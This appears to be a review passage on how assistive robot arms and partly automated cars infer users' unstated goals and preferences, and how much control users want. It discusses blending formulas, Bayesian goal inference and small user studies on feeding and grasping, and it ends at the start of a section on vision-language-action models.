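# Learning users' unstated preferences in shared autonomy and autonomous driving

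## Background: two settings in which a machine must learn an unstated preference

Shared autonomy controls a robot by combining a person's commands with actions the robot computes for itself. It helps where direct control is hard. For example, an assistive arm may have six or seven joints while its joystick has only two or three axes, so steering the arm by hand takes skill and patience. In a partly automated car, the car does most of the steering and a person can step in. In both settings the machine has to act on what the person wants, and people rarely state all of it. Roboticists call the unstated part a hidden preference, usually write it as θ (theta), and try to infer it from what people do, choose and say.

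A robot arm mounted on a wheelchair can feed a person who cannot lift a fork. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues built such a system with two men who had quadriplegia, and one of them ate ten meals with it at home over five days. He chose each piece of food in a camera image on his phone. The arm skewered it, moved to a resting position and waited until he was ready. Then a camera on the arm's wrist located his face, and the arm carried the fork to his mouth. Many people might use a machine like this. Nanavati and colleagues put the number of Americans who needed help with eating at 1.8 million in 2010, while *WAFFLE* (2025), a paper on timing a feeding robot's bites with wearable sensors, gives about 3.5 million.

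Suppose a partly automated car nears roadworks, with a traffic cone on one side of its path and a puddle on the other. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scene in a driving simulator. The driver makes a physical correction, nudging the steering wheel to change what the car was about to do, and the car shifts away from the cone and towards the puddle. The nudge alone doesn't show whether the driver cares about cones, wants another lane or, less plausibly, wants to drive through the puddle.

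### Blending two commands

Arbitration is the rule that decides how much of the executed motion comes from the person and how much from the robot. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treated it as a blend of the two, and Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, give the usual formula:

executed action = α × robot action + (1 − α) × user action

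The number α is the assistance level. At 0 the person controls everything, and at 1 the robot does.

Suppose the person pushes the joystick straight ahead, commanding 10 centimetres per second forwards. The robot's software locates the cup ahead and to the right, and its own command is 8 forwards and 6 to the right. With α at 0.25, the arm moves 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 10 = 9.5 forwards and 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 0 = 1.5 to the right, about 9 degrees off the person's line. With the same push and α at 0.75, it moves 8.5 forwards and 4.5 to the right, about 28 degrees off.

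Depending on the system, the formula can blend forces, velocities or positions, according to the review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025). Collier and colleagues blend only the direction of movement and let the joystick set the speed, so even at α = 1 the arm stops when the person lets go of the stick. Someone who dislikes a high α on another arm might well accept it on this one.

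Control can also be shared without blending. Designers can fix in advance who controls what, hand control over at set points, or divide the motion so that the person positions the robot's hand while the robot turns its wrist. These alternatives matter because people may want help with only some aspects of a task. An aspect is any part that a designer can automate on its own, such as a direction of motion or a phase of the task. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) divide feeding into picking up the bite, choosing when to offer it and transferring it to the mouth. They built versions of their robot that each automate one of these phases and leave the other choices to the person. Their participants showed no clear preference for more autonomy. A single α for the whole meal cannot express a wish for full help with picking up the bite and none with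 the timing, so each aspect needs its own α.

### Scoring behaviour with weighted features

Software needs a way to represent what a driver cares about before it can learn it. This is usually a reward function, which scores behaviour. Abi Nader and colleagues build theirs from features, which are measurable properties of a situation or motion, such as distance from an obstacle, collision risk or speed. Each feature has a weight that reflects how much it matters. A path's score is the weighted sum of its features, added up over every moment of the path, and the car plans the path with the highest score. Here the hidden preference θ is the driver's true set of weights, and the car has only an estimate of it.

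Inferring the weights means working backwards from the path a person chose to the weights that would have made it attractive. This requires an assumption about how people choose. Abi Nader and colleagues use a common one, that people choose better options more often, though not always. In its standard form, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its score. Researchers call a person who chooses this way noisily rational. The stricter assumption that people always take the best path would be fragile, because one slip of the hand would permanently rule out the driver's real preference.

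An invented case shows the arithmetic. Say the cone stands to the right of the car's path and the puddle lies to the left. Holding course leaves 0.5 metres of clearance to the cone and 1 metre to the puddle. Steering left by a metre leaves 1.5 metres to the cone and none to the puddle. Three drivers put different weights on the two clearances:

| Driver | Cone weight | Puddle weight | Score, holding course | Score, steering left | Chance of steering left |
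|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minds cones | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 82% |
| Minds puddles | 0.5 | 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 18% |
| Enjoys splashing | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 82% |

If the software starts with even odds between the driver who minds cones and the driver who minds puddles, one steer to the left raises the probability of "minds cones" to 82 per cent, and a second in the same conditions raises it to 95. But the driver who enjoys splashing steers left just as often as the one who minds cones, so repeating this scene cannot separate the two. To tell them apart, the software needs a different scene, a sensible starting guess about how people feel about puddles, or a few words from the driver.

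Milder versions of this ambiguity are common. In an example from Abi Nader and colleagues, a driver who slows down near roadworks may be generally cautious, worried about the workers, or keeping to what looks like the speed limit. The software can also assign weights only to the features its designers included. If it has no feature for workers, it will represent a driver's concern for them, if at all, as a dislike of cones, and the car will then keep well away from cones even on an empty road.

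### Goal, result and help

"Preference" can mean several things in these settings, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A goal is what the person is trying to get done, such as getting a particular cup or piece of chicken. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, use the word for any meaningful task or subtask, such as opening an oven. A preference about the result concerns how the motion turns out, whoever carries it out, such as keeping the cup away from a laptop or leaving a wide gap between the car and the cone. A preference about help concerns who does what. For example, someone may be glad to have the robot skewer the food but still want to decide when the fork comes.

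The man who used the feeding arm at home had all of these. Each bite was a goal. He adjusted the arm's resting position to keep it well clear of his computer, and he tried to make the fork approach from below his eye line. Both are preferences about the result. He wanted less automation in some cases and more in others. When the room's lighting confused the face detector, he did not want the arm to approach his face by itself, so he drove the fork to his mouth. When the researchers discussed letting him customise the software's model of the obstacles around him, he told them to automate it. He could set much of this through a menu, and he began each meal by checking the settings against that day's bed, chair, plate and table. The menu worked, but it relied on designers to foresee the right options and on him to keep the settings up to date.

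*Improving through Interaction* (2026), a paper on robots that learn which behaviour people like, describes a similar split. According to its review of earlier work, tasks such as assembly, rehabilitation and daily care often have an objective end goal, but people differ over how to reach it. People also value control over how the robot assists them, and may feel that a fully autonomous machine takes away some of their agency.

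### What a good guess at the goal leaves open

Much of the work on shared autonomy infers the user's goal, with a method similar to the one for weights. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) assumes that a person at the joystick tends to take high-reward routes to the goal, so that the probability of a movement rises exponentially with its reward. Each push of the stick then raises the probability of the goals it serves efficiently and lowers the probability of the others.

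Many systems tie the assistance level to that estimate. For the simpler of the two systems they compared, Javdani and colleagues used a confidence measure from Dragan and Srinivasa, 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the robot's hand to the nearest target and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 30 centimetres, a hand 6 centimetres from the cup gives a confidence of 0.8. If α equals the confidence, the robot supplies four-fifths of the motion. A more recent system, tested with 25 people in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), also raises α as confidence in the most probable goal increases. Farhadi and colleagues describe this as typical.

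Strong help towards the wrong cup is worse than no help, so it makes sense for the robot to hold back while the goal is in doubt. But the robot's confidence only limits how much help it can usefully give. It doesn't indicate how much help the person wants, and Collier and colleagues observe that these systems compute α without using user preferences. Under the distance rule, with the mouth as the target, a person who likes to time the bite would have the least control just as the fork came close.

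Telling people the robot's current guess about their goal does not change this. Belsare and colleagues showed the guess on a screen or had a synthetic voice announce it, and people then needed to make fewer corrections. But the blending rule was the same in every condition, so a person who agreed with the guess and wanted less help could get it only by pushing against the arm.

An estimate of the user's goal can also miss preferences about the result. One path to the cup may run over the laptop and another around it, and the estimate is the same for both. Javdani and colleagues saw something like this when ten people used their two systems to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. They looked closely at one participant who preferred the simpler system. This person's inputs sometimes opposed the other system's assistance, even when the researchers recalculated that assistance for the object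 the person wanted. They took this as a sign that the robot was not doing the task the way the person wanted. This illustrates the point but is weak evidence, because it comes from one participant.

A longer list of goals could capture some preferences. Fu and colleagues use a language model, an AI system trained on text, to propose new goals as the scene changes, and in principle it could list "take the cup round the laptop" as a separate goal. Their system also revises its movement routines based on how the person steered before, which should pick up some preferences about the result. Preferences about help are harder to capture this way, because two people can want the same task done, even along the same path, and differ only in how much of the work they want to do themselves. In 2013, Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study that arbitration should depend on the particular user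 as well as on the robot's confidence.

*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to guess what an instruction left out. The paper proposes future uses in shared autonomy, where a person may care which aspects of a task the robot assists with, and in autonomous driving, where people have preferences about which objects to avoid. Its experiments covered household tasks, such as throwing away a can for someone who would rather the robot kept clear of electronics. People leave such preferences unstated partly because some are hard to put into words, and partly because each additional object in the room multiplies the possible combinations, making a complete list impractical. Narrating each demonstration to the robot would supply some of the missing information, but Peng and colleagues consider that too great a burden.

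## Find out which help people want

Designers can't safely assume that people want whatever help gets a task done fastest and with the least effort. Several research groups have let people try different amounts of help and then choose between them or rate them, and the assumption did badly. The studies are small, though, and design flaws make some of their results less clear than they first appear.

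### People often pick slower help

Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, let people tune a robot arm's assistance to their own taste. Seventeen people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries, steered the arm with a joystick towards a mug, a box or a bowl. The robot guessed the target and blended in its own motion, and the assistance level α rose with its confidence in the guess. Three numbers controlled the rise: the confidence at which help started (a), the confidence at which it stopped growing (b), and the most help the robot would ever give (m). Between a and b the rule was

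α = m × (confidence − a) / (b − a)

An operator listened for requests such as "more" or "little less" and adjusted a, b and m to match. For example, if a is 0.2, b is 0.8 and m is 0.6, a confidence of 0.5 gives an α of 0.3. If the user asks for "more" and the operator lowers a and b by 0.1 and raises m by 0.1, the same confidence gives an α of about 0.47.

Everyone first tried steering with no help and with three preset levels of help, then spent about ten minutes adjusting the help, once for each of two tasks. In 7 of the 34 rounds of adjustment, the setting a person chose was clearly slower than the maximum help. In 14, it needed more switching of the joystick between modes, which is necessary because the stick can steer only part of the arm's motion at a time. People had already tried the maximum, so they knew what they were giving up. Gopinath and colleagues infer that their participants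 cared about something besides time and effort. That seems right, though the chosen setting was clearly slower in only a fifth of the rounds.

Between the first task and the second, participants with spinal cord injuries raised the amount of help and uninjured participants lowered it, even though the uninjured participants then did worse. The study had only four injured participants, all men, so it can't settle how injury affects the wish for help. But the difference is a reason for caution about the common practice of testing assistive robots on uninjured volunteers and assuming that their preferences carry over to the robots' intended users.

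People were willing to give up more time in a kitchen task. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked ten people at a sports event for US veterans to make popcorn with a robot arm. In one version, they drove the arm near a marker and tapped a screen, and software did the fiddly part. This took an average of 328 seconds and 17 mode switches. Using the joystick alone took 940 seconds and 165 mode switches, and people rated it as more mentally demanding. Seven of the ten still preferred the joystick alone, and nobody chose the screen version. The other three chose a version in which they could ask for help at any moment from an investigator playing the part of the robot's software.

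The participants said that driving the arm themselves gave them a sense of independence and accomplishment. Some liked having the software as a backup for days when they felt ill or got stuck. One participant, told they could hand over control by saying "robot takeover", answered "I'm not a coward". Styler and colleagues suspect that words like "help" and "takeover" put people off using a feature they might otherwise like.

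These ten participants were not typical users of such an arm, however. Their median score on a 128-point questionnaire about arm and hand function was 83, while the median for people who already own robot arms is 5. The event also attracts competitive people, and everyone used the software version first, so they already knew the task when they tried the joystick. Someone who finds a joystick exhausting may well choose differently, and one participant was too tired to finish the manual version.

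In a three-week study from 2010, *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to fetch objects from shelves with a robot arm. One group steered the gripper by hand. The other clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it. On a scale from −3 to +3, average satisfaction was 2.19 with manual control and 2.00 with the automatic mode.

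Later papers sometimes cite this as evidence that people prefer manual control, but no participant used both modes, so none could compare them. The gap of 0.19 is also small compared with the standard deviation of 0.67 in the automatic group's scores. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), the journal version, supports a more cautious reading. By the end of the three weeks, the manual users had sped up with practice and took about as long as the automatic users. The automatic mode demanded much less effort, but without a matching gain in satisfaction.

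In the 2010 data, satisfaction in the automatic group dropped sharply as people needed more clicks to finish the task (r = −0.90). In the manual group, it changed little with clicks (r = −0.30) or time (r = −0.10). The groups were too small for the exact figures to mean much, but people seem to forgive their own clumsiness more readily than the robot's. The two groups were about equally satisfied only where the automatic mode was performing near its best.

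People sometimes prefer automation to manual control. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026), 30 healthy adults worked in pairs to fetch food and drink with simulated robots, which they controlled with eye movements, brain signals and jaw clenches. Two of the 15 pairs finished the task with the least automation, 12 with shared autonomy and 10 with full automation. People generally preferred full automation, which was also by far the fastest and least tiring.

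The brain-signal decoder picked the right one of two options only about 59 per cent of the time, and it is hard to feel in charge when steering with an input that unreliable. Full automation also took its choices from brain signals alone, while the other two conditions used the eye tracker as well, so the result reflects the interface as much as the amount of automation. Still, it suggests that the appeal of doing things oneself depends on having controls that work.

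### Feeling in control, and how to measure it

Sense of agency is the psychological term for a person's feeling that they control what happens. Psychologists can measure it directly with a questionnaire, or indirectly by asking people to judge the delay between an action and its effect, which they tend to judge as shorter when they caused the effect themselves.

Collier and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure the sense of agency of 24 people, recruited through a university's participant pool, as they grasped a small can with a robot arm. They set α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling people which, then asked how much they agreed with four statements, such as that the arm had moved as if it obeyed their will. As α rose, agency scores fell and the arm's path got shorter, so higher agency scores tended to go with longer paths across the 120 observations (r = 0.52).

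The correlation arises because a low α leaves in more of the person's own steering, which produces both the wobbly path and the feeling of having made it. The detour itself doesn't make people feel in control. The 120 observations come from only 24 people, five from each, so the paper's very small p-value overstates how certain the correlation is. The trade-off isn't strict, since in some trials with a high α the path was close to the shortest possible and the person's agency score was still above neutral.

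A robot can't stop every few seconds to hand out a questionnaire, so Collier and colleagues propose a stand-in that software can compute as the arm moves. This is the disagreement angle, the angle between the direction the person commanded and the direction the arm actually took:

angle = arctan2( |executed × user| , executed · user )

The cross product is proportional to the sine of the angle between the two commands and the dot product to its cosine, so the speeds cancel in their ratio and only the difference in direction remains. In the earlier example of a push straight ahead with the cup to the right, the cross product at α = 0.25 is 15 and the dot product is 95, which gives the same 9 degrees.

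The idea rests on the comparator model from cognitive science, which holds that people compare what they expected an action to do with what it did and lose some of their sense of agency when the two visibly differ. In the data, larger angles went with lower agency scores. But α affects both, so it is unclear whether the angle would predict how much agency someone feels at a fixed α. The angle can also mislead. It falls to zero when a person gives up and pushes wherever the robot is already going, and it rises when the robot steers round a glass, even if the person is glad it did. Collier and colleagues offer it as a measure of only the immediate feeling of agency, not of a person's considered judgement of who was in control.

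The amount of automation may not even be the main thing that reduces the sense of agency. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much control they would feel over each, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then fitted a statistical model with one penalty for a robot that acts on its own (−0.865) and a larger one for a third party's involvement (−1.996). They counted the manufacturer of a fully autonomous robot as a third party, because it writes the program. Starting from 3.365 for a robot that the user drives, the model predicts:

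| Robot | Acts on its own | Who controls its program or movements | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| User drives it remotely | No | User | 3.4 |
| User teaches it by demonstration | Yes | User | 2.5 |
| Fully autonomous | Yes | Manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Hired operator drives it remotely | No | Operator | 1.4 |

Users therefore keep much of their sense of agency when a robot they have taught acts on its own, but lose most of it when a hired human operator makes every movement. For people who trust the operator, the model adds 1.25 to the sense of agency, which brings the hired operator level with the taught robot.

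The scale's lower limit would probably have forced something like the model's positive interaction term (0.980) in any case, though Yang and colleagues report it as a finding. Without that term, the two penalties added together would put the fully autonomous robot at 0.5, which is below the bottom of the scale. The participants were all between 18 and 34, and 18 of the 21 were women. They judged robots from a video and written descriptions, without using one.

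*Control Without Control* (2026) proposes that an autonomous assistive robot could leave a person feeling in control without any explicit control input, by responding to their natural signals. If that is right, a robot could be highly automated without greatly reducing its user's sense of agency. But this is a design proposal, and Collier and colleagues' results suggest that with ordinary blending, more automation does reduce the user's sense of agency.

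### What a dial can and can't show

Giving people a dial for α ought to be the most direct way to find out how much help they want. Collier and colleagues did this in the second half of their study. The same 24 people each made eight attempts at grasping a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee, and could turn the dial before or during each attempt. In 53.6 per cent of the 192 trials the average α was at or near 0.5. In 20.3 per cent it was around 1, and in 4.7 per cent 0.

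The results don't establish that most people want the work split evenly, because Collier and colleagues reset the dial to 0.5 before every trial. A person who left it there may have liked 0.5, not cared, or taken it for the recommended setting. Turning a dial while pushing and twisting a joystick is also a nuisance, and the researchers think the mental effort discouraged many people from adjusting it. They acknowledge that the default may have biased the result. Because every trial started at 0.5, the data can't distinguish these explanations.

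The trials away from 0.5 are more informative, since someone had to move the dial there. The dial didn't move during 66.7 per cent of trials, but it averaged near 0.5 in only 53.6 per cent. So in at least 13 per cent of trials, people must have set the dial somewhere else before they began and left it there.

Changes during a trial were less common. Collier and colleagues counted a change as perceptible if α varied with a standard deviation of at least 0.1, and 15.6 per cent of trials met this threshold. They based it on an earlier test in which people compared pairs of grasps. Most people could tell apart levels that differed by 0.2, but most judged levels that differed by 0.1 to be equal. A change of 0.2 gives a standard deviation of 0.1 only if it comes halfway through the trial. Even a change of 0.3 would not count if it came a tenth of the way in, because the standard deviation would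 be 0.09, so 15.6 per cent is probably an underestimate. If people can't feel steps finer than about 0.2, a dial with five or six positions would be enough.

A fairer version of the experiment would start the dial at random positions. The dial is measuring a preference if people who start at 0.2 and people who start at 0.8 end up near the same setting, and inertia if each group stays near where it started. Gopinath and colleagues' method has a milder form of the same problem, since adjustment always started from the middle preset for the first task and from wherever the first had ended for the second.

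### Help with each phase of a meal

To find out whether people want help with some phases and not others, Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a laboratory feeding study with ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57. In the low-autonomy mode, the person chose whether the fork should skewer the fruit straight down or at an angle, when the fork should come to the mouth, and whether it should approach level or tilted. Each partly autonomous mode left one of these decisions to the robot. Even in the low-autonomy mode, the robot planned and carried out every motion. One participant, who had access to a similar arm without autonomous features, estimated that manually steering one piece of fruit to his mouth would take 45 minutes. Trials in the study took 1.5 minutes on average.

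Each person had one low-autonomy trial and, for each phase, two trials with that phase automated, one without mistakes and one in which the robot made a deliberate mistake and recovered. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the modes. People agreed that low autonomy took more effort than the fully autonomous feeding they had tried earlier, but automating one phase didn't reduce the effort. This may be because people mind stopping to answer questions, and two of the three questions remained. They still leaned towards using the low-autonomy mode over the partly autonomous ones.

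Eight more people with mobility impairments rated videos of an actor using the same modes. Their average scores, out of 5, were:

| Phase the robot decided | Ease of use, no error | Ease of use, with error | Intention to use, no error | Intention to use, with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (low autonomy) | 3.67 | – | 4.00 | – |
| Picking up | 3.81 | 3.38 | 3.57 | 3.43 |
| Timing | 4.00 | 3.52 | 4.14 | 3.86 |
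| Transfer to the mouth | 3.86 | 3.71 | 4.00 | 3.57 |

Automatic timing scored best, and mistakes lowered every score. But the margins of error on intention to use are around 0.4 to 0.6, about as large as the gaps between modes. The eight participants also watched from the outside and saw the videos in a fixed order.

The laboratory participants said they would accept failed pick-ups about 30 per cent of the time and failed transfers about 25 per cent of the time. The timing error was a five-second delay after the person opened their mouth. Nobody noticed it, so the laboratory results don't show how much people mind a badly timed fork.

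The researchers tuned the system so that any skewering method the person chose would succeed, but deliberately made the robot's own choices fail sometimes, which favours low autonomy. However, the robot always recovered on its next try, so its mistakes had milder consequences than real ones would, which favours high autonomy. Collier and colleagues cite this study as showing that people tended to prefer modes that took more effort but left them in greater control. The ratings do lean that way, but they are weak evidence because the study had only ten participants and found no significant difference.

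The degree of impairment did make a significant difference. The six people with the most limited movement gave higher scores than the other four on the questions about control and effort, and they also found the robot more useful. The effect of the mode on scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups, so the higher scores are evidence of a warmer view of the robot in general, not of a wish for more automation. The interviews give more direct evidence of the help people wanted. One participant with very limited movement disliked going step by step and wanted to give a single command and leave everything to the robot except its speed. Another, with milder limits, wanted automation for most things but thought the robot should ask how to proceed after a failure.

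### Risk and company

The second part of Yang and colleagues' survey asked the 21 people to rank the four robots for different household jobs. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the fully autonomous robot or the one they could teach. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother while away from home, they most often ranked the robot they would drive themselves first. They were split on second place, and trust in the hired operator explained much of the split. Everyone who mentioned distrusting third parties ranked the robot they could teach above the one a hired operator would drive. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies, or fetching medication after surgery, people overwhelmingly wanted to drive the robot themselves, and they ranked the fully autonomous one last.

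People wanted more involvement in a job when they saw more risk in it, and when the helper was a robot rather than a human. This fits the idea that people keep control partly to guard against someone else's mistakes. It also means that a job's complexity is a poor guide to how much help people want. Sorting medicine bottles is simple, for example, but many people would not want to leave it to a robot.

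Company also changes what people want, at least in an interface. In an earlier experiment with the same ten people, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had the robot feed them either alone or while they chatted with their caregiver. When alone, they rated voice commands higher than a web page on a tablet. In company, they rated the web page higher, and one participant explained that the voice system interrupted the conversation. Another liked being able to say what he wanted and carry on talking, so not everyone shared the average preference. People may also have felt safer with a slower arm in company and a faster one alone, but the difference was not significant. The comparison of autonomy modes covered only eating alone, so we don't know whether someone who likes to time each bite when alone would rather have the robot do it in company.

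### What to measure first

For a designer starting on a new arm, the first thing to measure is the robot's error rate in each phase. This doesn't require asking for anyone's opinion, and people's answers to the other questions depend on it. If the arm drops half the strawberries, people's answers about whether they want automatic pick-up will reflect the arm's performance rather than their preference for automation. The tolerances of 30 and 25 per cent are a rough first target, but they come from ten people who had seen each kind of error once, with a quick recovery. Errors also give people a reason to want control. When Nanavati and colleagues took their feeding arm out of the laboratory, they found that mishaps were inevitable and that people could overcome many of them if they could pause the robot, send it back or take over. A person who wants control mainly to deal with mishaps may be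 happy with full automation and a good stop button.

*Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues, 2026) lists age, degree of disability, living arrangements and familiarity with technology among the factors that earlier work has linked to preferences. Diagnosis alone is too coarse a guide. It would be better to time people doing the task with their own joystick, switch or eye tracker, on a good day and on a tired one, because several of Styler and colleagues' participants wanted help only on bad days. The participants also have to be people who would use the robot, which is hard to arrange. In Fischer-Janzen and colleagues' work, people with severe motor disabilities answered an online survey, while the people who used the robot had no motor impairments.

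Researchers can then vary phase, risk and company in the same trials. The same person might eat yoghurt and hot soup, alone and with a friend, and choose separately who handles the pick-up, the timing and the transfer. The starting setting should vary at random. It is worth recording why people hand over or take back control, because when they do so may not depend on the phase. Styler and colleagues' participants asked for help at every stage from dispensing the kernels to placing the lid, for reasons that included tiredness, a blocked view and worry about spills. The trials should also last for weeks if possible, since Kim and colleagues' participants who used manual control were still improving over three weeks.

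Designers can't run trials like these for every user and every kitchen, but the trials can supply a sensible starting setting for a type of person and task. The robot then has to adjust that setting based on how the person steers or what the person tells it.

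## Learn the wanted help from a person's control inputs

Every joystick input is evidence about what a person wants, and providing it takes them no extra effort. Engineers have mostly used this evidence to infer which object someone is reaching for, and sometimes to learn how that person likes to do a task. Few have used it to infer which parts of the task the person would rather do alone, though much the same math would apply.

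### From pushes to probabilities

The robot begins with a list of possible goals and a probability for each. It also needs a model of how a person heading for each goal would steer. After every command, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each goal's probability by the likelihood of that command under that goal and rescaling the results to add up to 1. It starts from these new probabilities when the next command arrives.

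Fu and colleagues use a simple steering model. They take the angle between the person's push and the motion the robot would make towards the goal, and set the likelihood of the push proportional to

exp(β × (cos(angle) + 1))

where exp means e raised to the power in brackets and β controls how much each push counts. Suppose β is 2, and someone pushes straight at a cup while a bowl lies 60 degrees to one side. The cosine is 1 for the cup and 0.5 for the bowl, so the push is about 2.7 times as likely if the person wants the cup. From even odds, one push takes the cup's probability to 73 per cent, a second to 88 and a third to 95.

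The robot must not count its own movements as evidence of what the person wants. If it mistakenly starts helping the person reach for the bowl, the arm drifts that way, and software that used only the arm's path would assign the bowl a higher probability. Javdani and colleagues avoid this loop by calculating the probabilities from the person's commands alone.

### Helping before the goal is clear

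Many systems help with only the most likely goal, but Javdani and colleagues look for the movement that is best on average across all the goals. For each movement, their software estimates the total penalty the arm would accumulate by making that movement and then finishing the task for each goal. It averages these estimates, weighted by the goals' probabilities, and the arm makes the movement with the lowest average. Departing from the person's command adds to the penalty.

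Suppose a cup stands ahead and to the left of the robot's hand, and a bowl ahead and to the right. Moving forwards helps with both, so the arm moves forwards even when the person is equally likely to want either one. Sideways help cancels out in that case and grows with the gap between the two probabilities. If the cup has a probability of 80% and the bowl 20%, the arm pulls left at about 0.6 of full strength.

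An exact solution would take too long to compute, so the software plans as if the goal will be certain after the next step, a shortcut called hindsight optimisation. The robot therefore never moves just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this an advantage because people would probably find such probing frustrating.

The study's ten participants, all experienced in robotics, finished faster and with less joystick input using the new system than using the simpler blending system, but they still leaned towards the simpler one. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the simpler system) to 7 (prefer the new one), though this was not significantly different from neutral. One participant complained that the new system seemed to have a mind of its own.

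The robot helped move the hand and turned it to fit the object, and the person pressed a button to close it. People could not choose which part of the movement to get help with, so someone who wanted to turn the hand themselves could not.

More recent work also sets the assistance level to suit the task. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains goal inference and the choice of assistance level together. According to its analysis, the best level falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the surroundings restrict movement more. That rule would give the most help in tight spaces, even to someone who enjoys steering between two glasses and wants little help there.

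### When the input fits no known goal

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed goals, even if the person wants something else. Suppose there are two listed goals, equally probable at first, and a series of pushes has a likelihood of 1 in 10,000 under the first and 1 in 1,000,000 under the second. Neither goal explains the pushes well, but after rescaling the first gets 99 per cent. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, saw this when they moved a simulated arm along the best path to an unlisted goal. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, and a system that set its help by that probability would have taken all control away from the person.

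Their solution is to measure how well each goal explains the input before any rescaling. The software adds the cost of the path so far to the cost of the best way to finish, and subtracts the cost of the best path from the start. The result is the excess cost, and it is small if the person has been steering sensibly for that goal. Then

confidence = (time steps × dimensions of the command) / (2 × excess cost)

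and the assistance level α is 1 − 1/confidence, or 0 if the confidence is below 1. With 20 time steps and three dimensions, an excess cost of 7.5 gives a confidence of 4 and an α of 0.75. An excess cost of 40 gives a confidence of 0.75, so the person has full control.

If the confidence is low for every known goal, the robot asks the person for demonstrations, learns a cost function from them and adds it to the list. Zurek and colleagues tested this with 11 people, mostly with technical backgrounds, who steered a simulated arm with a keyboard. For a known goal, the method did about as well as ordinary blending. For an unknown goal and an unknown pouring task, blending pulled people towards the wrong place, while the new method let them steer as if unassisted. After five demonstrations of each task, the robot could help with both, and people needed less effort than without help.

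The confidence score can't easily distinguish a new task from shaky steering, because both raise the excess cost. A person with a tremor might therefore get little help with a familiar task. The study didn't test this, since its participants were students and other young adults from a university campus.

*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) needs no list of goals, because its robot learns from the everyday tasks people repeat, such as opening the same fridge. One neural network compresses the commands the person has given so far into a code that represents the task. A second takes the code and the arm's position and imitates what the person did there before. A third estimates how closely the current input resembles the person's past input, and α rises with the resemblance. Between uses, the system adds the latest recording to its data and retrains.

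Because the robot imitates one particular person, it can learn that person's preference about the result without anyone stating it. If someone always moves the cup around the laptop, the robot learns to do the same.

The danger is that the robot mistakes a new task for an old one. Jonnavittula and colleagues put a limit on the damage. In their simplest model, the person and the robot each push towards their own goal in proportion to the remaining distance. If the robot is fully convinced of the wrong goal, the arm settles at a point between the two, at an expected distance from the person's goal of at most

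maximum α × distance between the goals

If the designer caps α at 0.6 and the new goal is 10 centimetres from the old one, the arm could stop up to 6 centimetres short of the new goal. The hardest case is a goal close to an old one, such as a salt cellar put back a few centimetres from its usual place. Goals farther away cause less trouble because the input looks unfamiliar and α drops.

In simulations, the robot helped with a drawer it had seen five times and did not get in the way when the simulated person reached for a new cup. It learned up to 20 goals with little change in accuracy, but its performance fell as the number of more complicated skills, such as stabbing fruit or pushing a bowl, rose to eight. Jonnavittula and colleagues also ran two studies with non-disabled people and a pilot with one disabled adult who regularly uses robot arms. They report that their method matched existing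 approaches on known tasks and did better on new ones.

This method returns control to the person when their input is unfamiliar to the robot, but those may not be the times they want control. If someone likes pouring their own tea and pours it the same way every morning, the robot would learn the motion well and take over the step they most want to do themselves.

### Proposing new goals

Fu and colleagues build their changing list of goals into a particle filter, a standard technique that tracks something hidden with a changing set of weighted guesses, or particles. Here each particle is a possible goal. The language model proposes goals from a description of the scene and of the goals already completed or rejected. Once the oven is open, for example, putting food in it becomes a likely goal. The software collects proposals until no more than 5 per cent of them are goals proposed only once,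 then drops those goals. It uses the person's pushes to update the probabilities of the rest. If the pushes point away from every goal, the robot stops helping.

Once a goal's probability passes 0.8, the robot helps with an α of 0.1. Fu and colleagues keep α low so that the person can always override the robot, and they leave the gripper entirely to the person. The person can't change this division, for example by asking the robot to take over the gripper.

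Twelve people from a university campus tried the system on tabletop tasks. They succeeded about as often as with a plain joystick and took about as long, but spent less time steering. Eleven preferred it to the other three methods, and the twelfth preferred the plain joystick. For tasks that were new to the robot, people had to do all the steering in the first round, and by the third round every attempt succeeded. The low α may partly explain why this system was more popular than Javdani and colleagues' system, since an arm with an α of 0.1 moves almost exactly as the person commands.

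### Steering a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and words and outputs robot actions. These models can attempt many tasks without special programming, but they often fail when the robot touches an object.

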